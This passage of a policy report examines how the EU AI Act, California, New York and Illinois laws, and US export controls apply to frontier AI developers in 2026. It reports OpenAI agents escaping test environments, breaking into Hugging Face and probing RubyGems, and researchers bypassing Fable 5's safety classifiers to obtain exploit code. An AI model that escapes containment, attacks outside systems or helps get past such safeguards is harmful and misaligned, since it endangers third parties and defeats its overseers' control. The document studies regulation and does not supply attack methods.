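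The AI Office had also learned how much it depends on developers to report their own accidents. OpenAI filed a formal report about Hugging Face, but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that it filed none about an incident in May, in which its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent security researchers disclosed that incident in September and said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had done harmless tasks with the registry and that it could not confirm the researchers' account. OpenAI had also not reported a case in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised chat forum.

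OpenAI may have thought these incidents too minor to count. The Act requires "serious incidents" to be reported without undue delay, and it defines them mostly by their results, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. A model's escape from a test may fall outside the definition if it does little damage, even though a regulator would want to know about it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that future incidents may not be reportable. The American bill H.R. 9477 handles this better, because its reporting duty does not depend on actual harm.

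### Whether the Act covers models in testing

The larger legal problem is that the companies were still testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. According to recital 97, an introductory passage of the Act quoted in gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7* (2024), the definition of a general-purpose model should not cover models used only for research, development and prototyping before release. Several lawyers conclude that a laboratory accident is outside the Commission's powers.

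The Commission has given two accounts of when the Act applies to a model. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports the Commission as saying that the duty to assess and reduce a model's systemic risks applies "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a more cautious answer from a Commission official, who said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

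These answers are hard to reconcile. If the duties apply from the start of pre-training, a developer must contain its model from then on, but if they apply only once a model has escaped, the developer has no legal duty to contain it until containment has failed. Bloomberg's sources described a theory closer to the first answer, in which the breach would be a failure to assess risks properly during internal research.

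The first answer has some support in the text. A developer has to notify the Commission while a model above the threshold is still in development, which would be odd if the law did not cover models before their release. Article 55 also requires providers to address risks from developing a model as well as from selling it. Recital 97 states that a company must comply with the Act once it puts the model on the market, so a developer cannot use the exemption to release a model without assessing it.

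The objection is that the Act is a product law. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that its central concepts, such as "placing on the market", do not easily fit a model that no customer has ever used. He sees no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to such a model. A developer could keep its most capable model for its own research indefinitely, and the Commission could not withdraw that model from the European market because it had never been on it. The Commission would have to rely on fines and risk-reduction measures, and the developer would dispute its authority to impose either.

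The facts of each incident may matter more than the general question. The Next Web reported that one of the two OpenAI models involved was Sol, the company's flagship. If Sol was already on sale in Europe, OpenAI would have trouble calling it an unreleased research model just because the company was testing it again.

The incidents also took place before the Commission's power to fine began on August 2, 2026, and European law generally forbids a penalty that did not exist at the time of the conduct. A case about the July break-ins alone would therefore be weak. The Commission would have a stronger case over failures that continued after August 2, such as a risk assessment that a company never corrected, or over a misleading answer to the requests it sent in the fall.

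Even clearly winning these points might not prevent the next incident. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider threatened with a market restriction can say it has fixed the problem, or has shut the model down and now uses another. He proposes that regulators say in advance what they can require, including limits on a model's internet access until the developer fixes the safety problem. He also suggests checking whether companies keep the promises they made in the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, promising to reassess risks after serious incidents and to add safeguards when risks become unacceptable. Checking those promises would partly avoid the argument about testing, but breaking one is not by itself one of the four grounds for a fine.

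### Staff, precedent and pressure from Washington

The AI Office has few people for this work. Christoph describes the unit that oversees models with systemic risk as small, and cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. The Office competes for experts with companies that pay far more. It plans to draw on the Scientific Panel and on specialized AI safety firms, according to Bertuzzi (2026), *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* Outsiders can test a model, but officials still have to decide which cases to open, read companies' answers and defend the decisions in court.

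Recent amendments to the Act have added to the AI Office's workload. It now also supervises AI systems whose provider built the underlying model, and AI systems within very large online platforms and search engines. People already disagree about what the Office should prioritize. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Bertuzzi that the Commission should not spend all its resources on cyberattacks and loss of control at the expense of fundamental rights. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, hoped the Office would avoid "niche concerns" and work closely with the officials who regulate online platforms.

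Those officials enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which offers the nearest precedent. Its duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023, and within months the Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter. Cases against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta followed. Christoph notes that none of them led to a fine in the first year, but he argues that platforms took the law more seriously once they saw the Commission asking questions and publishing preliminary findings. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation of X under the same law over sexually explicit images connected with its AI tool Grok, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

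The precedent suggests that a fine against OpenAI or Anthropic is unlikely before 2028. It may take longer, because the platform team was larger and had years of experience with competition cases, while the AI Office is starting with a dispute over the scope of its law. A frontier developer may release several new models before a case about an old one ends, so a slow fine is less useful here than against a social network.

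Most of the companies concerned are American, and the Trump administration treats European digital rules as attacks on American business. The Next Web reported that Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after the Commission fined Google $1 billion in July 2026 under a different law, the Digital Markets Act. According to ZDFheute, an EU official told the news agency AFP that Europe's dependence on the United States affects enforcement. ZDFheute also reported in October that Brussels was not discussing a ban on any model.

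The US government can also make it harder for the EU to get evidence. The EU spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed in June 2026. ZDFheute reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency waited months to test the leading models, partly because the United States briefly blocked exports, and that an official conceded this could happen again. Article 92 gives the Commission a right to inspect a model's weights, but a developer under a US export ban would have to violate either the ban or the AI Act.

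Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the powers are sufficient but that the AI Office needs political backing, money and expertise to use them. He is probably right about models already on the market. Because the AI Office has so few staff and any large fine could trigger the threatened US tariffs, the first cases seem most likely to end in binding commitments. These would spare the Commission a court battle over unreleased models and give Washington less reason to retaliate, and the companies could accept them without admitting a breach.

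## State laws in California, New York and Illinois: fines and outside audits

Most American frontier developers are based in California, so its courts can reach their executives, records and bank accounts far more easily than the European Commission can. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which had stronger enforcement tools than any of the state laws that followed, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He signed a milder law, SB 53, in September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed that December, and Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026. These three laws make developers publish safety plans and report accidents, and the largest fine for a first violation is $1 million.

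### The tools lost with SB 1047

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, the bill required a developer to write a safety protocol and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant promptly stopping the training and every copy of the model under its control. The developer also had to hire an outside auditor every year. When a customer rented enough computing power to train a covered model, the cloud provider had to verify the customer's identity, assess its plans and be able to cut off its access.

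If a violation killed or injured someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a fine of up to 10 percent of the market price of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for a later violation. For the $310 million training run in the earlier example, the maximum fines would be $31 million and $93 million. The attorney general could also ask a court to order a developer to stop breaking the law.

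A fine tied to compute grows with the industry and needs no new legislation. But the cost of training is a poor measure of what a company gains from a breach. If the chance of punishment is 20 percent, a $31 million fine deters only breaches worth less than $6.2 million to the company.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Opponents argued that Congress should set the rules for frontier models and that the bill would slow research and drive companies out of California. Developers of open models feared liability for what other people did with their models' weights.

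Newsom objected mainly to how the bill determined which models it covered. In his veto message of September 29, 2024, he argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He then set up a working group to recommend a better approach, as Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) recounts. The group wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*.

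SB 53 kept the 10^26 threshold but dropped most of the enforcement tools. It does not base fines on compute or require a shutdown capability, customer checks by cloud providers, or outside audits. Its penalty clause does not mention court orders to stop. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the tech industry.

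### What the three laws require

All three laws apply to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. In California and Illinois, the count includes fine-tuning. The laws put extra duties on "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York originally defined large developers by what they spent on compute. An amendment switched to revenue and cut the maximum fines by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The law firm Bond, Schoeneck & King reports that Governor Kathy Hochul had pressed for lower penalties.

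Every frontier developer must publish a report with each new model, covering matters such as its intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", its plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. Illinois defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The company writes the framework itself and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

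In California and Illinois, large developers must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from using their models internally. This requirement covers some of the laboratory work that the EU's product law may miss.

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* differ more on other points. New York's act has features of both, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

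| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
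| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who can sue for the fine | Attorney general only | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |
| Whistleblowers | Ban on retaliation; anonymous internal channel | No section of its own; general labor law applies | Ban on retaliation; anonymous internal channel |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |

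Whistleblowers in California can sue a company that retaliates against them, but under SB 53 they can win only an injunction and attorneys' fees, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). These remedies offer little to an employee who risks a well-paid career.

The fines apply only to large developers, as the California Legislature's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026) makes explicit for California. A young company that spends $310 million on a training run but had little revenue the year before must report a critical safety incident, yet it owes no fine under that section if it fails to do so.

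The definition of a critical safety incident leaves a larger gap. In California and Illinois, loss of control over a model or theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 injured nobody, so OpenAI could argue that SB 53 did not require a report.

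### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The act revives the annual outside audit from SB 1047. The audit duty begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first counts as large, whichever is later. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the delay gives the field about a year and a half to build auditing expertise.

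The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must be competent for the work and have experience employing or contracting specialists in frontier model safety. The act does not mention past consulting work, which the European Commission must consider before appointing an expert. It also doesn't stop a developer that dislikes one year's report from hiring a different firm the next year.

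The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises and take no notes. The auditor's signed report must state whether the developer substantially complied and explain any material deviations. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the developer has given senior staff the authority to carry them out.

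Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact trade secrets and anything that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The legislature apparently expected officials to see some unredacted reports, because another clause exempts any they hold from public-records requests. But the audit clause gives officials no clear right to demand one, so they would probably need a subpoena. The developer must keep the full report for at least five years.

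The auditor checks whether the developer followed its framework and met the act's publication rules, not whether its models are safe, so a developer with a weak framework can pass by following it. The audit should still raise the chance of punishment in the deterrence formula, because an auditor who finds a broken promise has to describe it in a report that goes to the attorney general. The fine for a first violation is still only $1 million.

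Illinois also makes large developers pay for administering the act, which may help its regulators avoid some of the AI Office's staffing problems. From January 2027, each large developer must file an annual statement of its ownership and contacts. The penalty for operating without one is $1,000 a day, which OpenAI receives in revenue within a second.

### Complaints that OpenAI broke its own framework

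The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its framework by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk, and the group read the framework as requiring special safeguards against deception and sabotage by any model with that rating.

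Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. OpenAI conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for this ability. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

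A state that enforces a company's own promises has to prove what the company meant by them, so companies benefit from vague drafting. The Midas Project's next complaint, in September, alleged that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This complaint was simpler because an official can check whether a document exists without interpreting a framework.

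California had not announced any fines under SB 53 by early December 2026, 11 months after the law took effect. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force.

### State action after the Hugging Face break-in

The attorneys general who responded to the July incident relied heavily on older, more general laws. Fifteen of them, from states including Iowa, Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on August 3. Their letter (Iowa Attorney General, 2026) suggested that OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. It told the company to preserve 11 categories of records and not to punish whistleblowers. It also asked OpenAI to "cease and desist" from tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking until the company could show that it could run them responsibly. No court had ordered this, so OpenAI could decline without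 defying a binding order.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI around the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order calling for research into a "kill switch" for rogue AI agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Two years earlier, he had vetoed a bill that would have required developers to have something similar.

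California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and of testing dangerous models in an environment they could escape from. It brings one claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and another that treats OpenAI's testing as a public nuisance. Bonta wants a court to order changes, confiscate profits and impose penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

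According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says this is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The figure is OpenAI's own count of incidents, not of confirmed cyberattacks. Even so, the difference shows that a company can leave out a lot when it chooses what to publish.

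A subpoena does not guarantee full answers. California alleges that OpenAI answered one with public information, blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that it would continue to share information with Bonta's office (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

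Private groups cannot sue under the three frontier laws, but they can try suing under California's Unfair Competition Law. Four nonprofits did so in November. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Private plaintiffs under that law must show that they lost money or property, which may be hard for groups worried mainly about future disasters.

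Florida is suing both OpenAI and Sam Altman personally, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users.

### Whether a $1 million fine matters

The largest developers can treat the $1 million fine itself as a cost of doing business. OpenAI takes in that much about every ten minutes. At a 20 percent chance of punishment, the fine deters only breaches worth less than $200,000. California would have to prove 1,000 separate violations to reach the $1 billion penalty in the earlier example. Unlike the federal bill H.R. 9477, SB 53 does not count each day as a new violation.

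Defenders of these laws can reply that companies fear publicity, lawsuits and court orders more than fines. The evidence on publicity is mixed. OpenAI disputed the February complaint, and seven months later the same group accused it again. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and asked California to toughen SB 53, a law it had opposed. But the break-in would have drawn heavy press coverage even without a state law.

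The case for lawsuits is stronger. If a court applied Bonta's $2,500 penalty to 80 losses of control, once for each of the two OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, less than one SB 53 fine. But courts can also penalize each misleading statement separately. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 for each deceptive communication about its pelvic mesh implants. An injunction could cost OpenAI even more if it barred tests that the company needs to finish its next model. Defying the injunction would be contempt of court.

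SB 53 can help with such cases because it requires a company to publish its safety promises, and a prosecutor can use a broken promise as evidence of deception. But the large penalties and court orders come from general business law, which California had long before SB 53. These cases are also slow. Bonta sued four months after the break-in, and a final judgment may take years.

### Federal attempts to preempt state laws

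Congress can override, or preempt, state laws on AI, and the Trump administration wants to eliminate most of them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. Hochul signed the RAISE Act days later, according to the National Law Review.

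An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court ruling, an agency with authority from Congress, or a new statute. The Federal Communications Commission had already suggested it might use its own powers to override state AI laws. California Attorney General Bonta and 23 other attorneys general objected in *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025).

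In June 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a narrower discussion draft. For three years, it would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development of" AI models, meaning what a developer does before release, according to Mondaq. States could still regulate models after release and enforce laws that apply to every business. In exchange, large developers would have to disclose information and submit to audits by federally designated private verifiers.

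A developer can satisfy the Illinois act by meeting a federal standard instead, if that standard requires independent audits and the state finds it at least equivalent to the act. Pritzker would have preferred Congress to legislate first, but he told Capitol News Illinois and other reporters at the signing that Congress had been unwilling.

Under the June draft, states would probably lose their rules on testing and internal use, during which the 2026 incidents happened. California's case against OpenAI could probably continue, because unfair competition and nuisance law apply to any business. States would have fewer reports and audits to warn them of danger, and would depend more on suing after an accident.

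## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block every foreign national's access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell its foreign users from its American ones, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. Most customers regained access on July 1. The department relied on export law, which Congress wrote to control what leaves the country. Ten days before the Commerce order, President Trump's executive order on frontier AI had disclaimed any authority to create mandatory licensing.

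### From a bypass to a shutdown

Anthropic had released the models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that they share one underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organizations could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 was for the general public, and smaller AI systems called classifiers screened requests to it and blocked risky ones. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people, and anyone who got past all of Fable 5's safeguards would have had much the same tool.

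Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way to get past some of them. Their technique led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of the report, and accounts of what followed differ. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) also reports the administration's complaint that the company had not responded seriously.

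Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It required the company, until further notice, to get a license before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg story in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. It took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time.

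### How dangerous the bypass was

Sacks said that the bypass was serious enough to make a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. He described the export controls as a reluctant last resort. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that at least one company besides Amazon also warned the government.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the bypass as narrow. The company said officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Before the release, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped it probe Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours. None had found a "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous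 abilities. Anthropic believed that no developer could yet prevent every narrow bypass, and that a rule requiring a recall whenever one was found would therefore stop nearly all new frontier releases.

The company later tested other models on the same material. Many less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the code that exploited one of the vulnerabilities. If these results are right, a foreign intelligence service could use a Chinese model to get anything the order denied it.

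Anthropic stood to benefit from that conclusion, but it also reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Lutnick said little in response. When he lifted the controls, he wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reported.

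The timing gives the government a better argument. On June 12 officials did not have Anthropic's comparison with other models. They knew that someone had got past some of the safeguards on a model that was exceptionally good at hacking, that the public had been using it for three days, and, if Sacks is right, that its developer would not withdraw it. A regulator who waits for complete tests may act too late. That risk could justify a pause of a few days while experts examined the report. It is harder to see why the pause had to last more than two weeks, or why Lutnick could not tell the company what was wrong.

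### Negotiating the models' return

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on June 15, and talks continued daily. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

On June 26 Lutnick let approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. He reserved the right to change the list of organizations at any time. Fable 5 remained under the ban until June 30, when he withdrew the license requirement for both models. Fable 5 became available to the general public again the next day.

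The Commerce Department dropped the requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, to notify officials quickly of serious bypasses, and to supply computing power for government research. It said it was already doing some of this work.

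Early access was supposed to be voluntary under the executive order of June 2, but Anthropic made its promises while the government was keeping the company's best product off the market, and weeks after it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. The promises are also less secure than the commitments that the European Commission can make legally binding, since the department's most obvious response to a broken promise would be to send another letter.

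### How one letter can impose a license requirement

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licenses for exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which sent the 2024 survey of AI developers, writes and enforces the rules under the act, called the Export Administration Regulations.

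BIS usually controls an item by publishing a rule. It can also notify a single company, through an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a license for certain transactions. The letter takes effect without publication or public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often as a first step toward a public rule. Those letters named particular customers, whereas Lutnick's covered all foreigners.

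The order could reach people inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there, the release legally counts as an export to that person's home country. A company might therefore need a license to show a blueprint to a foreign engineer in its own office. US citizens, permanent residents and certain protected individuals do not count as foreign persons, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports*.

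Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One is the Act's section on interim controls for emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities provide some factual basis for the finding of risk. But the law firm knows of no precedent for using these grounds to require a license for every foreign person, whatever the country or purpose. The department could argue that because people can lie about their nationality online, a service open to Canadians is in practice open to Chinese intelligence officers. But a determined officer could pose as an American just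 as easily, which is a reason for better identity checks.

The ground based on emerging technology is not limited to particular countries, but the department may have skipped the interagency and public notice process that the Act requires before the government identifies a technology as emerging. On June 18 four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process. In their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted. They requested answers by June 26, the day he partly relaxed the order.

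### Whether using a model remotely is an export

The order's legality depends mostly on what a foreign user receives. Export law applies most clearly to a model's weights, because anyone who copies them has the model. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, calls weights the cleanest fit for export law, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* agrees that giving someone access to weights is probably a release of technology. The Biden administration issued a rule to control exports of weights in January 2025, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May.

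Ordinary customers never receive the weights, which stay on the servers that run the model. A control on weights would therefore affect Anthropic's foreign employees but not its customers. Rozenshtein warns that it could also keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

Customers do receive the model's answers. The Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and controlled items include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein thinks an answer that helps someone make such a tool could arguably count as technology. This reading is reasonable, since it would be odd if an engineer needed a license to email those instructions abroad but a model's operator did not need one to provide them to customers there.

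Instead of using this theory, Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves. It did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help to make. Most of the models' answers have nothing to do with hacking. The Harvard essay adds that future answers don't yet exist, and that BIS has said potential access to technology is not by itself a release.

The order mainly restricted access to the running service. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that letting a foreigner use software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions were still on its website in June 2026, and companies had relied on them for years. In January, the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to remote use. This suggests that the bill's supporters doubted existing law covered remote use, though legislators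 sometimes pass a bill just to remove uncertainty.

The department's best reply may be to point to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a competing model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this to its models. If access lets a rival copy much of what a model can do, the department could argue that giving access is a transfer of technology.

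The Harvard essay answers with an analogy to software. Programmers write source code, and computers run a translated form called object code. A skilled person can, with difficulty, work backward from object code to something like the source. Yet under the definition in BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export. If object code doesn't count despite the risk of reverse engineering, it is hard to see why a chat with a model should count.

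Rozenshtein called the order's legal basis "plausible" on June 15, a day before Bloomberg published the letter. He compared it favorably with the Pentagon's earlier action against Anthropic but, like the order's critics, thought it far from clear that remote use is an export. The department could probably have restricted the weights, and perhaps dangerous answers if it had identified them. Its legal case was weak for cutting off foreigners who only wanted to use the service, such as lawyers or students, and they were probably most of the foreign users it cut off.

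### The customer that sued

Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued the government. Legion, based in San Jose, California, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. It had built its platform on Fable 5, and the order cut off its software developers in Canada. It filed the suit on June 23 in federal court in Washington, D.C., and called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential," according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use the model and that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

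Lutnick lifted the order a week later, and Legion dropped its claims, according to *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026). No court ruled on whether using a model is an export, so the department can use the same theory again. It could also avoid a ruling again by withdrawing the new order, because an official can usually do that faster than a court can decide a hard question.

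### The Pentagon's supply-chain designations

Some observers suspected that the government was singling out Anthropic, because the two were already fighting in court. In late 2025 the Pentagon had asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but still refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27, 2026, to agree, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). He threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk if it refused. He said he might instead declare it essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act, the law behind the 2023 reporting order, to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. Trump ordered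 all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

This kind of pressure works through lost sales, because a contractor that wants to keep its military work has a strong reason to drop a blacklisted supplier. The blacklisting did not require Anthropic to turn anything off, and other customers could keep using Claude.

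Hegseth used two statutes, and the courts have disagreed about them. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that he had violated the first, which defines a supply-chain risk as sabotage or subversion by an adversary. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand, and she issued a permanent injunction. By then the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque.

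On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the designation under the second statute by two votes to one. That law covers "any person" who may manipulate how a product works, and the majority held that the manipulation need not be malicious, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains. The majority found it enough that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse certain tasks. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, wrote that Congress had in mind threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that a contractor must now accept the secretary's demands or risk becoming an official security threat.

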